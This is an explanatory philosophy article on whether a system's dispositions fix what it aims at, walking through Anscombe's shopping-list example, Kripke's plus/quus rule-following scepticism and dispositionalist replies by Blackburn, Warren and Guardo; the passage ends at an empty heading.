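# Can a system's dispositions determine what it is aiming at?

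## What is the difference between tending to do something and aiming at it?

Philosophers of mind and action distinguish a system's dispositions from its aims. A *disposition* is what a system would do in given circumstances, including circumstances that never arise. A glass that is never dropped is still disposed to break if dropped. An *aim* is what a system is trying to bring about or conform to, such as a person's intention, an animal's goal or an objective that engineers attribute to a machine. A system's dispositions usually fit its aims, so someone who aims to catch the 8.15 train would tend to start running if the station clock showed 8.14. But a person who means to add may keep forgetting to carry, and philosophers disagree about whether all of a system's dispositions, taken together, determine its aims. Researchers in artificial intelligence face a version of this problem when they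 try to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour.

### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) described a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose that both pieces of paper have "butter" on them, but the basket contains margarine. The detective can correct his record by crossing out a word, but the shopper can't correct his mistake by changing the list, because the mistake is in what he did. Anscombe remarks that if his wife pointed to the margarine, he would hardly thank her and change the word on the list. This is true whether he wrote the list himself, in which case it expresses his intention, or his wife wrote it, in which case it serves as an order.

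The two papers could be identical and the basket is the same, but the papers relate differently to the purchases. The shopping list supplies a *standard of correctness*, which sorts a system's acts into those that accord with its aim and those that do not. Buying butter accords with the man's aim and buying margarine does not, so when he comes home with margarine, he has made a *performance error*, an act that fails by the standard of the aim he has rather than succeeding at some other aim. The same purchase could have been a success if he had changed his mind at the shelf because margarine was cheaper. He would then have done what he was aiming to do, and the list would merely be out of date.

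Not every mismatch between list and basket is an error of this kind. *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost, 2012) points to another of Anscombe's shoppers, who goes out for shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells any. He doesn't achieve his aim, but he hasn't bungled anything.

Not all performance errors come from false beliefs, though some philosophers have thought so. The shopper may well have mistaken the margarine for butter, in which case a false belief explains the error. But Anscombe also describes someone who tells herself that she is pressing Button A and presses Button B. As Frost points out, this could happen through clumsiness alone, when she knows where Button A is but her thumb lands in the wrong place.

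Desires alone do not set standards like these. Frost imagines having an unwelcome desire to murder someone out of curiosity. A person who leaves such a desire unfulfilled has made no mistake. He could get something wrong only once he decides to act on it. He then has an *intention*, the aim of an agent that has settled on doing something.

### Direction of fit

Later philosophers, above all John Searle, generalized the shopping story into a doctrine about *direction of fit*. *Against representations with two directions of fit* explains the idea in terms of which has to change when a representation and the world don't match. Beliefs, reports and the detective's record have to change to fit the world. With intentions, orders and shopping lists, the world has to change instead, as when the shopper goes back for the butter.

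The distinction then depends on what "has to" means. We can read the words *descriptively*, as a statement about what is, was or would be the case. The philosopher Michael Smith did so in 1994. On his account, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to make it so. If this account worked, dispositions would distinguish the detective's kind of state from the shopper's.

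Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give counterexamples for both states. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan wants her team to win but stops wanting this as soon as the team starts losing. The first case could be excluded by requiring that the driver accept the perception as accurate, but accepting it as accurate is itself a belief, which is what the account is meant to explain.

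The other option is to read "has to" *normatively*, as a claim about what ought to happen or what there is reason to do. On this reading, beliefs ought to match the world, and the world ought to match our intentions or desires. The second claim is hard to accept as stated because, as Frost notes, there is no moral sense in which the world ought to change to suit a desire to murder. Sobel and Copp add that a normative account that relies on the difference between a belief's being true and a desire's being satisfied already assumes the distinction it was meant to explain.

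Philosophers disagree about whether Anscombe held any such doctrine. She never used the phrase "direction of fit", and Frost argues that she was comparing a state of mind (a belief that can be false) with an event (a performance that can go wrong), not two states of mind with opposite directions of fit. *Against representations with two directions of fit* responds to a similar argument by saying that the shopping story does involve the same two items, things listed and things bought, with the priority reversed. On either reading, the man's mistake is in his performance, as Anscombe said.

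Even if someone repaired Smith's proposal, it would only distinguish a desire for butter from a belief about butter. It assumes that the state concerns butter. It would not answer the separate and harder question of what makes butter, rather than margarine or whatever he happens to pick up, the thing the man is after.

### Evidence, fixing and oughts

Three questions about dispositions and aims are easily confused: whether dispositions are evidence of an aim, whether they *fix* it (make it the case that the system has this aim and not another), and whether the aim is normative.

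Hardly anyone doubts that dispositions are evidence of aims. Anscombe observes that a description of what a man is doing is often also a true description of what he intends. When his actual behaviour leaves his intention open, facts about what he would do in other circumstances can narrow it down. In one of her best-known examples, a man pumps water he knows is poisoned into a house. He might want to kill the people inside, or he might be indifferent to their fate and only doing his job. His arm moves the same way in either case. But on learning that the poison had lost its strength, a man who only wanted his wages would carry on pumping, while a poisoner would have no further reason to.

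A system's dispositions might only be evidence of what it is aiming at, or they might be what makes it have that aim. In the case of marriage, for example, rings and a shared surname are evidence that two people are married, but a legal ceremony made them married.

The distinction between tending to do something and aiming at it remains even when we know all of a person's dispositions. Suppose an observer has a complete table of what the shopper would do in every possible situation. The table shows that when butter and margarine come in similar yellow tubs, he takes the margarine. One description of him is that he aims to buy butter and makes a mistake whenever the tubs look alike. Another is that he aims to buy butter when the tubs look different and margarine when they look alike, and never makes a mistake. Both descriptions fit the whole table, so further observation could not decide between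 them. No one would believe the second description, but we still need to explain what makes it false.

The table also has a line for what the man would do if someone showed him the label: he would put the margarine back. That is excellent evidence that he was after butter, and perhaps it is also what makes it true that he was. But using this line to settle his aim gives what he would do after reading the label more authority than what he would do at the shelf, and the table only pairs circumstances with acts, without ranking them. Someone who thinks that dispositions fix aims must say which dispositions count and why, without choosing them because they are the ones in which he gets it right.

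In 1982, Saul Kripke published the best-known argument that dispositions fail to determine what a person means or intends. The argument concerns what determines meaning and intention, not what evidence we have for them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, Kripke's imagined sceptic grants people perfect memory and does not rely on their calculating badly. He asks whether there is anything determinate for them to remember.

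Another question is whether an aim is normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who intends to see Sartre's play *No Exit* on Wednesday. Going to the play accords with the intention, and staying at home to grade logic exams does not. Most philosophers accept that much. They disagree about the stronger claim that, because of the intention, the person also ought to go, in the sense of having some reason to.

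If the would-be murderer decides to act and his shot goes wide, the shot counts as a miss. It fails a bare standard of correctness, but it does not follow that he ought to have aimed better or that anyone has a reason to regret the miss. He did have a reason not to fire at all. That is a real ought, and it does not come from his aim, since it applies to him whatever he was trying to hit.

The word "mistake" sounds like a criticism, so it is easy to confuse failing by some standard with doing what one ought not to do. Showing that intentions don't create oughts doesn't show that nothing counts as failing to carry them out. Similarly, even if facts about what a system would do can never establish what it ought to do, they might still set a standard by which some of its acts succeed and others fail.

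### Why mistakes are the test

The simplest theory of aims is that a system aims at whatever it tends to do. This theory can account for occasional errors. If a bookkeeper adds correctly all year but drops a digit once, the slip counts as an error because it departs from her usual tendency.

The simple theory has trouble with errors that are themselves tendencies. A child who has never learned to carry adds 27 and 15 by adding 7 and 5, writing down the 2, forgetting the 1, and then adding the 2 and the 1 in the tens column to get 32. She makes the same mistake every time. Her teacher thinks she is trying to add and failing in a regular way, and so explains carrying to her. The simple theory implies that she isn't trying to add. She tends to produce sums without the carried digits, so that would be her aim, and she would achieve it every time. If an aim were just whatever a system tends to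 do, no system could systematically fail at what it was aiming at. But people plainly do, including the shopper who is fooled by yellow tubs every week.

Frost traces a related difficulty to the way philosophers usually think about capacities. On most theories, the only way to exercise a capacity to do something is to do it, so a failure can't be an exercise of that capacity. Frost proposes instead that minds have *fallible capacities*, whose exercises include mistakes as well as successes. The child's 32 would then be an imperfect exercise of a capacity to add. This allows for systematic error, but it also has an implication that many philosophers would rather not accept. On this view, a fallible capacity is inherently normative because it favours success over failure by its very nature, so no purely descriptive account of it is adequate.

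An account of aims can also be too permissive about what counts as error. If any behaviour could count as a failed attempt at any aim, a falling rock could count as trying and failing to fly. A good account has to allow that the child can be trying to add even if every answer is wrong, while ruling out that the rock is trying to fly.

### The main candidate answers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely discussed proposals about what fixes an aim, in the debate that followed Kripke's book, have been the appeal to dispositions and the view that no reduction is possible.

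- Dispositionalists hold that a suitably chosen part of what a system would do, such as what it would do in favourable conditions or after correction, fixes its aim.
- Others look to the mechanism inside the system, and hold that the procedure it runs fixes what it is aiming at.
- Historical theories make the aim depend on the past, and in particular on what evolution, learning or design shaped the system to do.
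- Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever aims figure in the best overall interpretation of its behaviour.
- Non-reductionists hold that having an aim is a basic fact, which no description in other terms can replace.
- Sceptics hold that no fact about the system fixes its aim, although some of them add that a community can still have good grounds for talking as if it had one.

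## Why might a person's dispositions fail to settle which rule they intend?

Kripke set out his argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He was presenting "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, and did not claim it as his own view. Wittgenstein might not have accepted it either, so philosophers often credit it to an imaginary author called "Kripke's Wittgenstein" or "Kripkenstein".

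### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has been adding numbers since childhood. She has done only finitely many sums, all involving numbers smaller than 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and 57 is an arbitrary choice.) Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she confidently answers 125.

In *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, Guardo (2023) explains that Jones's answer, 125, can be correct in two ways. It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. It is also correct in what Kripke calls the "metalinguistic" sense if the function she has always intended by "+" gives 125 for those two numbers.

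Kripke imagines a sceptic who accepts the arithmetic and questions the claim about what she intended. Perhaps, the sceptic suggests, Jones has always used "+" for a different function, *quus* or *quaddition*, which Kripke writes as ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

If Jones intended quaddition all along, the answer that accords with her intention is 5. By saying 125 she has made a mistake.

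Kripke agrees that this suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is. The fact must make addition, not quaddition, the function she intended. It must also show why she is justified in answering 125, since she doesn't think she is guessing.

The sceptic's challenge is about what Jones intended in the past because he could hardly state it if he began by doubting that anyone's words now mean anything. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, explains how the doubt then spreads to the present. Everything that is true of Jones today will be part of her past tomorrow, so if a complete record of her past will not settle tomorrow what she meant today, nothing about her settles it today either.

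### Why better information would not help

The sceptic grants Jones perfect memory of every thought, sensation and mood she has had. Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, describes her as having "unlimited and omniscient access" to these facts, and also includes the behaviour and dispositions of the other people in her speech community.

Granting all this makes Kripke's sceptic unlike those who doubt that we can know about other minds or the distant past, who think there may be facts that our limited powers can't reach. Kripke's sceptic supposes that we have no such limits. Wright describes the strategy in two steps. We first work out where the facts about meaning would have to be if there were any, and then imagine someone who knows everything in that area. If even she can't justify a claim about what she meant, we should conclude that there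 was no fact to know. The sceptic talks about doubt and justification only as a way to reach that conclusion.

The strategy has two weak points. First, it assumes that the relevant facts are about Jones's behaviour or mental life, so a theory based on other facts, such as the evolutionary history of her species, would need a separate reply. Second, it works by elimination. Kripke rejects about ten candidates one by one, which is why Guardo calls the argument inductive. A candidate that Kripke overlooked or dismissed too quickly could still be the right one.

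### Past answers, instructions and images

Jones can't show which rule she intends by citing the answers she has already given, because plus and quus agree on every sum she has done.

Guardo argues that this trick works on old cases as well as new ones. Suppose that Jones had already answered 125 to 68 + 57 last year. We would know what she said, but an answer is metalinguistically correct if it accords with what she intended. She could have intended quaddition last year and answered 125 by mistake.

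Jones might reply that she learned addition as a procedure rather than a list of answers. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushes the heaps together and counts the result, and this works even for numbers she has never encountered. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*, where quounting a heap is the same as counting it unless someone formed the heap from two others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. Jones could define "count", but the sceptic could reinterpret the words of that definition too. If she says that one of her instructions can't be reinterpreted, she has to explain why, which was the original question.

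Mental images don't settle which rule a person intends either. Wright shows why with the word "green". Suppose a man remembers picturing a green leaf whenever he used the word. We can't learn more about what he meant from this image than from a real leaf he had pointed to. The image adds one more example to a finite set of examples, and many different rules fit any such set.

He needs a thought general enough to cover every case. Perhaps he once said to himself that "green" doesn't stand for anything that an object could keep only by changing colour. But this thought contains the word "colour", and the sceptic can give that word a deviant meaning too. Wright concludes that Jones and the man face a dilemma, because only a general thought covers enough cases, but such a thought helps only if something has already settled how to interpret it.

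Someone might object that addition is a much simpler hypothesis than quaddition. Kripke replies that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what Jones intended, but it can't help us understand what either hypothesis amounts to. The sceptic wanted to know what determines her intention, and simplicity is only evidence about what she intended.

Kripke is less decisive about the proposal that intending addition is a basic state of mind that we can't explain in other terms. He admits that this "may in a sense be irrefutable", but calls it desperate because he thinks its defenders don't explain how a state of a finite mind could contain the right answer to every possible sum.

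### Hume's problem and Goodman's

The sceptic's argument differs from the problem of induction, which goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, though the two can look alike. Hume asked what reason we have to expect the future to resemble the past. For example, what justifies our confidence that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it always has? Tomorrow we will find out whether it rises, even if we had no good reason for our prediction. But Jones could know exactly what she will say to every future sum and still be unable to tell the sceptic which of those answers would accord with what she intends.

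A closer relative is the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue". In Wright's version, an object is grue if it is green and the time is before a certain New Year's Day, or if it is blue and the time is later. Until that day, every green emerald anyone has examined is also grue. Goodman wanted to know why we should predict that emeralds will stay green rather than grue. Kripke's sceptic uses the same example to ask whether people who have been saying "green" all this time meant green or grue. Goodman's puzzle takes for granted that we know what the two words mean, which the sceptic doesn't let us assume.

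*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* describes it as strange that Kripke called this the most radical and original sceptical problem in the history of philosophy while also comparing it with the work of Hume, Goodman and others. But a problem can be new even when its parts are familiar. Goodman showed how to construct rival rules, and the sceptic uses this method to challenge something Goodman never questioned.

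### What Jones would have said

The most natural reply to the sceptic is that Jones's past includes her dispositions as well as her actions. If someone had asked her yesterday for 68 + 57, she would have said 125, whereas someone who intended quaddition would have said 5. On the simple dispositional account, to intend addition by "+" is just to be disposed to answer such questions with the sum.

This reply defeats the sceptic's original suggestion. Quaddition starts to differ from addition at 57, and Jones is disposed to give the sum for many numbers above 57. So dispositions rule out some hypotheses that her past answers leave open. Kripke thinks they still don't rule out enough, and raises three problems.

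#### Finitude

Some numbers are so large that Jones would die before anyone finished reading them to her, so she isn't disposed to give any answer for their sum. The sceptic can therefore introduce a function that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *skaddition*. It agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for Jones to handle, and gives 5 for the rest. Everything Jones is disposed to say fits both functions equally well.

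A defender of the dispositional account could appeal to what the person would say under ideal conditions, with a much longer life and a much bigger brain. Kripke replies that no one has any idea what would happen if we enlarged her brain that way. She might go mad, or start to follow a rule like quus. We could stipulate that the bigger brain would allow her to carry out her intentions, but then we would be using her intentions to explain what she intends.

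Miller strengthens this reply by considering what the ideal conditions must exclude. If Jones meant subtraction by "+", she would answer 11 to "68 + 57". If she meant multiplication, she would answer 3,876. The ideal conditions must guarantee that she doesn't mean any of the infinitely many functions like these. A long life and a big brain can't guarantee that. Adding the condition that she means addition would, but the account would then be circular.

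#### Error

Kripke's second problem concerns people like the child who never learned to carry. A man with the same habit answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. On the simple account, he intends a function like addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct value of that function for 19 and 19.

As with the shopper, the account can't ignore the dispositions that lead to mistakes, because we can't tell which those are without already knowing what the man intends.

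This is worse than the finitude problem in one respect. Jones had no disposition at all for very large numbers, whereas the man who forgets to carry has a definite disposition that picks out the wrong function. A longer life and a bigger brain wouldn't help him, because he could go on forgetting to carry forever.

#### Normativity

Suppose Jones were immortal and never made a mistake, so her dispositions matched addition for every pair of numbers. The finitude and error problems would disappear, but Kripke would still object. On the dispositional account, if Jones meant addition, she will answer 125. Kripke thinks instead that if she intends to keep to what she meant by "+", she *should* answer 125. "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative ...", he writes on page 37. He regards this as his most basic objection and thinks almost all the others reduce to it.

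It is less clear whether this "should" expresses only a standard of correctness or also a reason for Jones to answer 125. Most commentators take Kripke to mean that there are true or warranted ways of using a meaningful word. Ginsborg (2020), in *Going on as one ought*, thinks Kripke is instead concerned with whether someone is going on as she ought to, given how she used the word before.

The error problem remains even if intentions give no one a reason to do anything. It requires only that an answer can fail to match what a person intends, as 28 does when the man adding forgets to carry.

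### Intentions and desires

The sceptic's argument about what people intend by a symbol also applies to what they are trying to do. The answer 125 accords with intending addition by "+", just as buying butter accords with the shopper's aim. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, smoking a Bolivar Number 3 cigar satisfies a desire to smoke one, and smoking a Café Crème does not. In each case, the sceptic can ask what makes some acts accord with the state of mind and others not.

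Suppose a man resolves to buy butter every Saturday and does so for years. All his purchases so far also fit a resolution to buy butter until the end of 2030 and margarine after that. He may remember saying to himself "butter, every week", but the sceptic can reinterpret "butter" in that instruction as easily as he reinterpreted "count". If the man appeals to what he would do in future, he has to account for the times when he would pick up margarine by mistake.

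Even an intention to buy butter just once has to distinguish the countless acts that would carry it out, involving different shops, brands and tubs, from the countless others that would not. It has to classify acts the man has never considered, too.

The sceptic's argument applies to thoughts and plans as much as to words. As the philosopher Paul Boghossian observed in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, it relies only on the fact that a state or expression has content, not on what kind of thing has that content. Guardo argues that Kripke treated two challenges as one. The first is about the mental state of intending something by a sign, and the second is about the meaning of the sign itself. Someone who answered only the second would explain what "+" means in English without explaining what makes Jones intend addition.

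Kripke's claim about what a person *should* do is hard to extend to desires, because an unfulfilled desire isn't a mistake, as Frost's unwelcome desire to murder showed. But a desire still has to be for one thing rather than another, so the sceptic can ask what makes it a desire for that thing.

### The sceptical solution

Kripke thought it would be "insane and intolerable" to conclude that no one ever means anything. He distinguished two ways to avoid this conclusion. A *straight solution* finds the fact the sceptic says is missing. A *sceptical solution* concedes that no such fact exists and argues that our ordinary talk of meaning never needed one. He took Wittgenstein to be offering a sceptical solution, and compared it with Hume's treatment of causation.

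The solution asks when people are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "+", and what use saying so is to them, instead of asking what would make it true. They may say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for simple sums, and when her wrong answers are not bizarre. To illustrate the use, Kripke imagines going to a grocer with a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer counts aloud to five and hands over an apple at each number. Shopping would be impossible if customers couldn't trust grocers to count as they do, and saying that someone means five by "five" is a way to express that trust.

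This solution handles error better than the dispositional account. Someone who says that 19 + 19 is 28 has followed recognizably the same procedure as everyone else but missed a step, so the community can say that he means addition and has made a mistake. It would not say this of someone who answered 5 to 68 + 57.

The solution also implies that a person considered on her own can't be following one rule rather than another. A Robinson Crusoe who had been alone since birth would have nobody to agree or disagree with, so there would be no difference between using a word correctly and merely thinking he was.

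The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that a community is no better off than an individual. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a community's dispositions are finite too, so they fit skaddition as well as addition, and whatever seems right to the whole community will be right as far as it can tell. This objection would defeat a theory on which the community's dispositions fix what its members mean. The sceptical solution avoids it by offering the community's agreement only as grounds for saying that Jones means addition, while denying that the agreement, or anything else, makes this true.

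### Does the solution assume what it denies?

That denial leads to a more serious objection. The sceptical solution says that people are entitled to say "Jones means addition" under certain conditions. So there must be a difference between saying it with and without that entitlement, which means that some rule governs the sentence. Suppose the rule is to say it of people whose answers agree with ours. The sceptic can propose another rule, on which we should say it of people whose answers agree with ours until 2030, and after that of people whose answers disagree. Everything anyone has said so far fits both rules.

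If something makes it the case that we are following the first rule, then there are facts about which rules people follow, and the sceptic was wrong. If nothing does, then nothing determines whether anyone is entitled to say that Jones means addition, and the solution fails. Boghossian and others have made versions of this objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail. Calling talk of meaning false but useful doesn't help, because using it well would still involve following some rule.

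A description of what people are inclined to say doesn't distinguish when they are entitled to say it from when the whole community is wrong. This remains a problem even if, as a defender could say, people just do agree about when to call someone an adder, and this agreement is a brute fact that needs no further rule behind it. Kripke says something like this about agreement in general.

George Wilson, another of Kripke's commentators, thinks the charge rests on a misreading. On his view, the argument allows that there are facts about meaning and rejects only a certain picture of them, in which speakers pick out a property in advance and so set the standard for all their later uses of a word. He thinks that what people mean "gets settled only over the course of time". This would save the sceptical solution from contradiction, but critics reply that the sceptic can still ask which rule was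 settled on in any given case.

The view that there are no facts about meaning or intention may well be incoherent. Even so, its incoherence would not establish which fact makes addition the rule Jones intends. It would only show that Kripke's sceptic wrongly rejected some candidate or left one out. Philosophers have tried hardest to defend the dispositional candidate.

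## Can better-chosen dispositions settle it?

Defenders of the dispositional account have responded to Kripke's problems of finitude, error and normativity by choosing the dispositions more carefully. They have to find dispositions that match addition for every pair of numbers, including those Jones can't reach and those she gets wrong. They also have to give some reason to believe that having these dispositions amounts to meaning addition. Kusch (2006), in *Dispositions and extensions*, reports that almost all commentators think the matching can be done, though he defends Kripke's Wittgenstein.

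### Sums that nobody could finish

Blackburn (1984) points out in *The Individual Strikes Back* that even an ordinary glass has a disposition that covers infinitely many cases, because there is no end to the places and surfaces on which it could break. It would break if someone banged it on a rock on Alpha Centauri. It would decay before it got there, but we don't conclude that it is fragile only near the Earth. Similarly, Jones can't finish adding two enormous numbers, but there is an answer she would reach by repeating the procedures she uses for small ones. Blackburn suggests that this is the answer that accords with what she means.

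The sceptic might say that we don't know how Jones's dispositions extend. Perhaps she is disposed to say that 3 + 5 is 8 only when this isn't part of some gigantic calculation. Blackburn replies that we could equally suspect a glass of being "shmittle", meaning that it breaks when struck except in some untried circumstances. This is a doubt about whether we can know anything's dispositions, and Kripke's sceptic was supposed to grant us that knowledge.

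The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Blackburn's talk of procedures because using a procedure is already following a rule. It also reports Boghossian's 2015 reply. To imagine the glass breaking on Alpha Centauri, we only have to move it, and its existing physical structure would make it break. But to imagine Jones dealing with numbers too big for any human brain, we have to give her a different brain, perhaps one the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but no one thinks this shows she has the potential to be world champion.

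*Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) makes a similar point about a diamond cup. The cup would break if someone first gave it the structure of glass and then struck it, but we learn nothing from this about the cup as it is. What Jones means by "+" is supposed to be a fact about her as she is.

Boghossian's reply works well against the idea that Jones would do the enormous sum in her head. It works less well if she only needs to take more of the small steps she can already take. Jared Warren developed this version in 2020. As Guardo explains it, Jones may have no immediate answer to 1,091 + 2,906, but she can work through the columns and get 3,997. Suppose she is so slow that she would die before reaching the fourteenth column of a longer sum. If that column has a 1 above a 3, she is still disposed to add 1 and 3, and no single column requires a bigger brain. Warren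 says that she has a *composite disposition* to give the answer that all these smaller dispositions would produce if we linked them together.

Composite dispositions are the best reply to the finitude problem, but they produce the right answer only if Jones gets every step right. If she makes a mistake in one column out of 10,000, she would make about a hundred in a sum a million columns long, and linking her actual dispositions together would give the wrong total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren admits that solving the finitude problem depends on solving the error problem.

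Someone might say instead that Jones does have a disposition to complete the enormous sum, and that her death merely stops it from showing, as foam packaging stops a fragile glass from breaking. But Jones is also disposed to die within a century, and we need a reason to treat that disposition as interfering with her disposition to add, rather than treating both as parts of what she is disposed to do. Guardo mentions a worry of this kind that Alexander Bird and Toby Handfield raised in 2008. The natural answer is that she is trying to add and isn't trying to die, but that assumes the very aim her dispositions are supposed to determine.

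### Normal conditions

People often make mistakes because they are tired, drunk or distracted, so one reply to the error problem is that only what Jones would say in normal or ideal conditions determines what she means.

Critics reply that this is circular, because "normal" seems to mean "when she gets it right". The man who forgets to carry would answer 38 to 19 + 19 in conditions that made him remember. Whether he performs well or badly in those conditions depends on whether he means addition, which is what we were trying to establish.

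The defender therefore has to specify the conditions without mentioning meaning, and Guardo considers two attempts. The first gives Jones the longer life and bigger brain that Kripke discussed. Guardo grants that her answers would then match addition, but like the diamond cup turned to glass, she would no longer have the structure she actually has. The second leaves her brain alone and gives her a very long life with an endless supply of pencils and paper. But some people would go on making the same mistakes on paper forever. Other conditions may avoid both difficulties, but if we choose them because they produce sums, we are assuming that "+" means addition.

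Warren tries to avoid the circle. He proposes that Jones means addition by "+" if, in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, she is stably disposed to answer with the sum. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside her is interfering with her general cognitive functioning, so she isn't drunk, exhausted or badly hung over, and there are no mind-bending chemicals in the air. In Guardo's version, an answer is stable if she tends to arrive at it again whenever she checks. None of these conditions refers to what she means. They also deal with many ordinary errors, such as when a bookkeeper drops a digit late at night, or drops one when fresh but would notice on checking.

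The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to Warren that Miller raised to ideal conditions. Unless we specify that Jones means addition in normal situations, it seems that she could reliably give the sum in those situations while meaning some function like quaddition, and so be reliably wrong.

This seems to ask too much of Warren. He claims that meaning addition consists in being disposed to give Jones's answers in these conditions, not that her answers are evidence of some further fact about what she means. If he is right, she can't have those dispositions and mean quaddition, just as a glass can't contain H₂O without containing water. Anyone who assumes at the start that she could is already assuming that his account is false.

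A more convincing objection would describe a realistic person whose dispositions, of the kind Warren picks out, don't match what he means. The man who forgets to carry may well be one. He can be sober and well rested, and he gets 28 every time he checks. On Warren's account he doesn't mean addition, so his teacher is wrong to think that he is trying to add and failing. Warren could accept this verdict, but then his account would handle systematic errors no better than the simple one did.

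Another question is what counts as interference. Alcohol, coffee and schooling all change how a brain works. To count only some of these changes as interference, we need to know what the brain is supposed to do. Guardo notes that Warren assumes we can explain this by how the brain's functions came about. If so, part of the standard for Jones's answers comes from the past, not from anything she would now do.

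Guardo's own objection, which he calls the *Privilege Argument*, would apply even if Warren's account matched addition perfectly. Jones may be disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 when she is clear-headed and 5 when she has taken LSD. She has both dispositions now, just as a person can be disposed to agree to a polite request and refuse a rude one. Guardo asks why only her clear-headed answers should determine what she means. Warren can't reply that 125 is the right answer, because on Warren's account it is right only because her clear-headed dispositions are the ones that count.

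According to Guardo, Warren has shown at most that *if* these dispositions determine meaning, then we aren't hopelessly wrong about what our words mean. Guardo says we still need a reason to believe that the dispositions do determine meaning. He compares the dispositionalist view with the view in neuroscience that storing general knowledge, such as the knowledge that elephants have trunks, consists in certain facts about the neocortex. Neuroscientists can support their view with studies of brain injuries and brain imaging, and they have a rough idea of how the explanation would go. He thinks dispositionalists have nothing comparable.

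A dispositionalist could answer that a theory needs no further defence if it gives the right verdict in every case. But it would be more satisfying to find dispositions whose special status comes from Jones herself.

### Taking an answer back

Suppose the man who wrote 28 for 19 + 19 counts out two piles of 19 marbles, pushes them together and counts 38. He rechecks his working, sees that he forgot to carry the 1 and crosses out the 28. Another man also writes 28, but he means addition without carrying by "+". When someone shows him the marbles, he agrees that there are 38 and says that this has nothing to do with his answer. The two men might give the same answers to a whole page of sums, but only the first would correct his after counting marbles.

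Blackburn uses dispositions like these to reply to the error problem. He points out that a person who calculates is disposed to withdraw and replace answers as well as to give them. He proposes that "+" stands for the function that fits her *extended dispositions*. An answer fits them if she would give it and keep it after investigation, or if she would accept it after repeating procedures she is disposed to use, however many times it took.

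This works in a case that Warren's conditions don't cover, since the first man was sober and rested when he made his mistake. It also helps with the problem about the shopper, whose complete table of dispositions paired circumstances with acts but didn't rank them. When the man crosses out 28 and writes 38, he replaces one of his answers with the other, so a philosopher doesn't have to decide which to count. The shopper does something similar when he reads the label and puts the margarine back.

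Blackburn thinks that people who follow strange rules usually show it in other ways too. Suppose a foreman tells a bricklayer to add bricks to a stack two at a time, and the bricklayer takes this to mean two at a time up to 1,000 and four at a time after that. If he can't carry four bricks at once, he may well complain to the foreman straight away, before he reaches 1,000. But this kind of evidence is less useful for ruling out a rule like skaddition, which differs from addition only for numbers nobody will ever reach, because no one has a practical reason to complain about those.

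Self-correction is the most promising of these replies to the error problem, but it depends on what counts as investigation. A timid pupil might give the correct answer, 125, and then change it to 115 because her teacher frowned. We don't want the frown to determine what she meant, so we have to distinguish investigating an answer from giving in to pressure. Defining investigation as whatever leads her to the answer she meant would make the account circular again.

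A person's dispositions to correct himself can also be faulty. Someone might check 19 + 19 by the same bad method and get 28 again. If he were shown the marbles, he might insist that somebody had miscounted. If he would stick to 28 whatever anyone showed him, Blackburn's test implies that 28 is the correct answer given what he means.

This might be the right verdict on someone who had no use for the number 38. But suppose he relies on his sums to decide how many chairs to put out for two groups of 19 guests, and is baffled when ten people have to stand. He seems to be trying to add, and to be both bad at it and stubborn. A dispositionalist can point out that being baffled is one of his dispositions too. But she then needs a way to weigh his bafflement against his refusal to change the answer, and he hasn't ranked the two.

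Dispositions to correct oneself can also conflict. A woman might trust the marbles on some days and her written method on others, and always withdraw whichever answer she got first. The answer she keeps would then depend on which check she does last. Asking what she would say if she noticed that the two checks disagree might settle the matter, but those dispositions could also be faulty or conflict with each other.

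In some cases the best conclusion is that there is no definite answer. A child halfway through learning arithmetic may not yet mean addition rather than some muddled version of it, and leaving her meaning indeterminate would not be a flaw in a theory. But it would be a flaw to leave meaning indeterminate for every adult who checks their work carelessly.

Finally, someone who takes back an answer may be changing his mind rather than correcting a mistake. Blackburn himself says there is nothing improper in deciding that yesterday's rule for "+" isn't the best one and adopting another. Suppose the second man, who really did mean addition without carrying, comes to think that ordinary addition would be more useful. He too would cross out 28 and write 38. To know whether he was admitting a mistake, we would need to know what he was aiming at when he wrote 28. If he also went back and changed last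 week's sums, that would be good evidence that he thought he had got them wrong, but he might only be updating his records to suit the new rule.

Blackburn doesn't claim that extended dispositions would solve the normativity problem, even if someone could deal with all these cases. He agrees with Kripke that dispositions could at most select the function a person means, and wouldn't explain what it is for her to be faithful to a rule she adopted earlier.

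### A sense that the answer is appropriate

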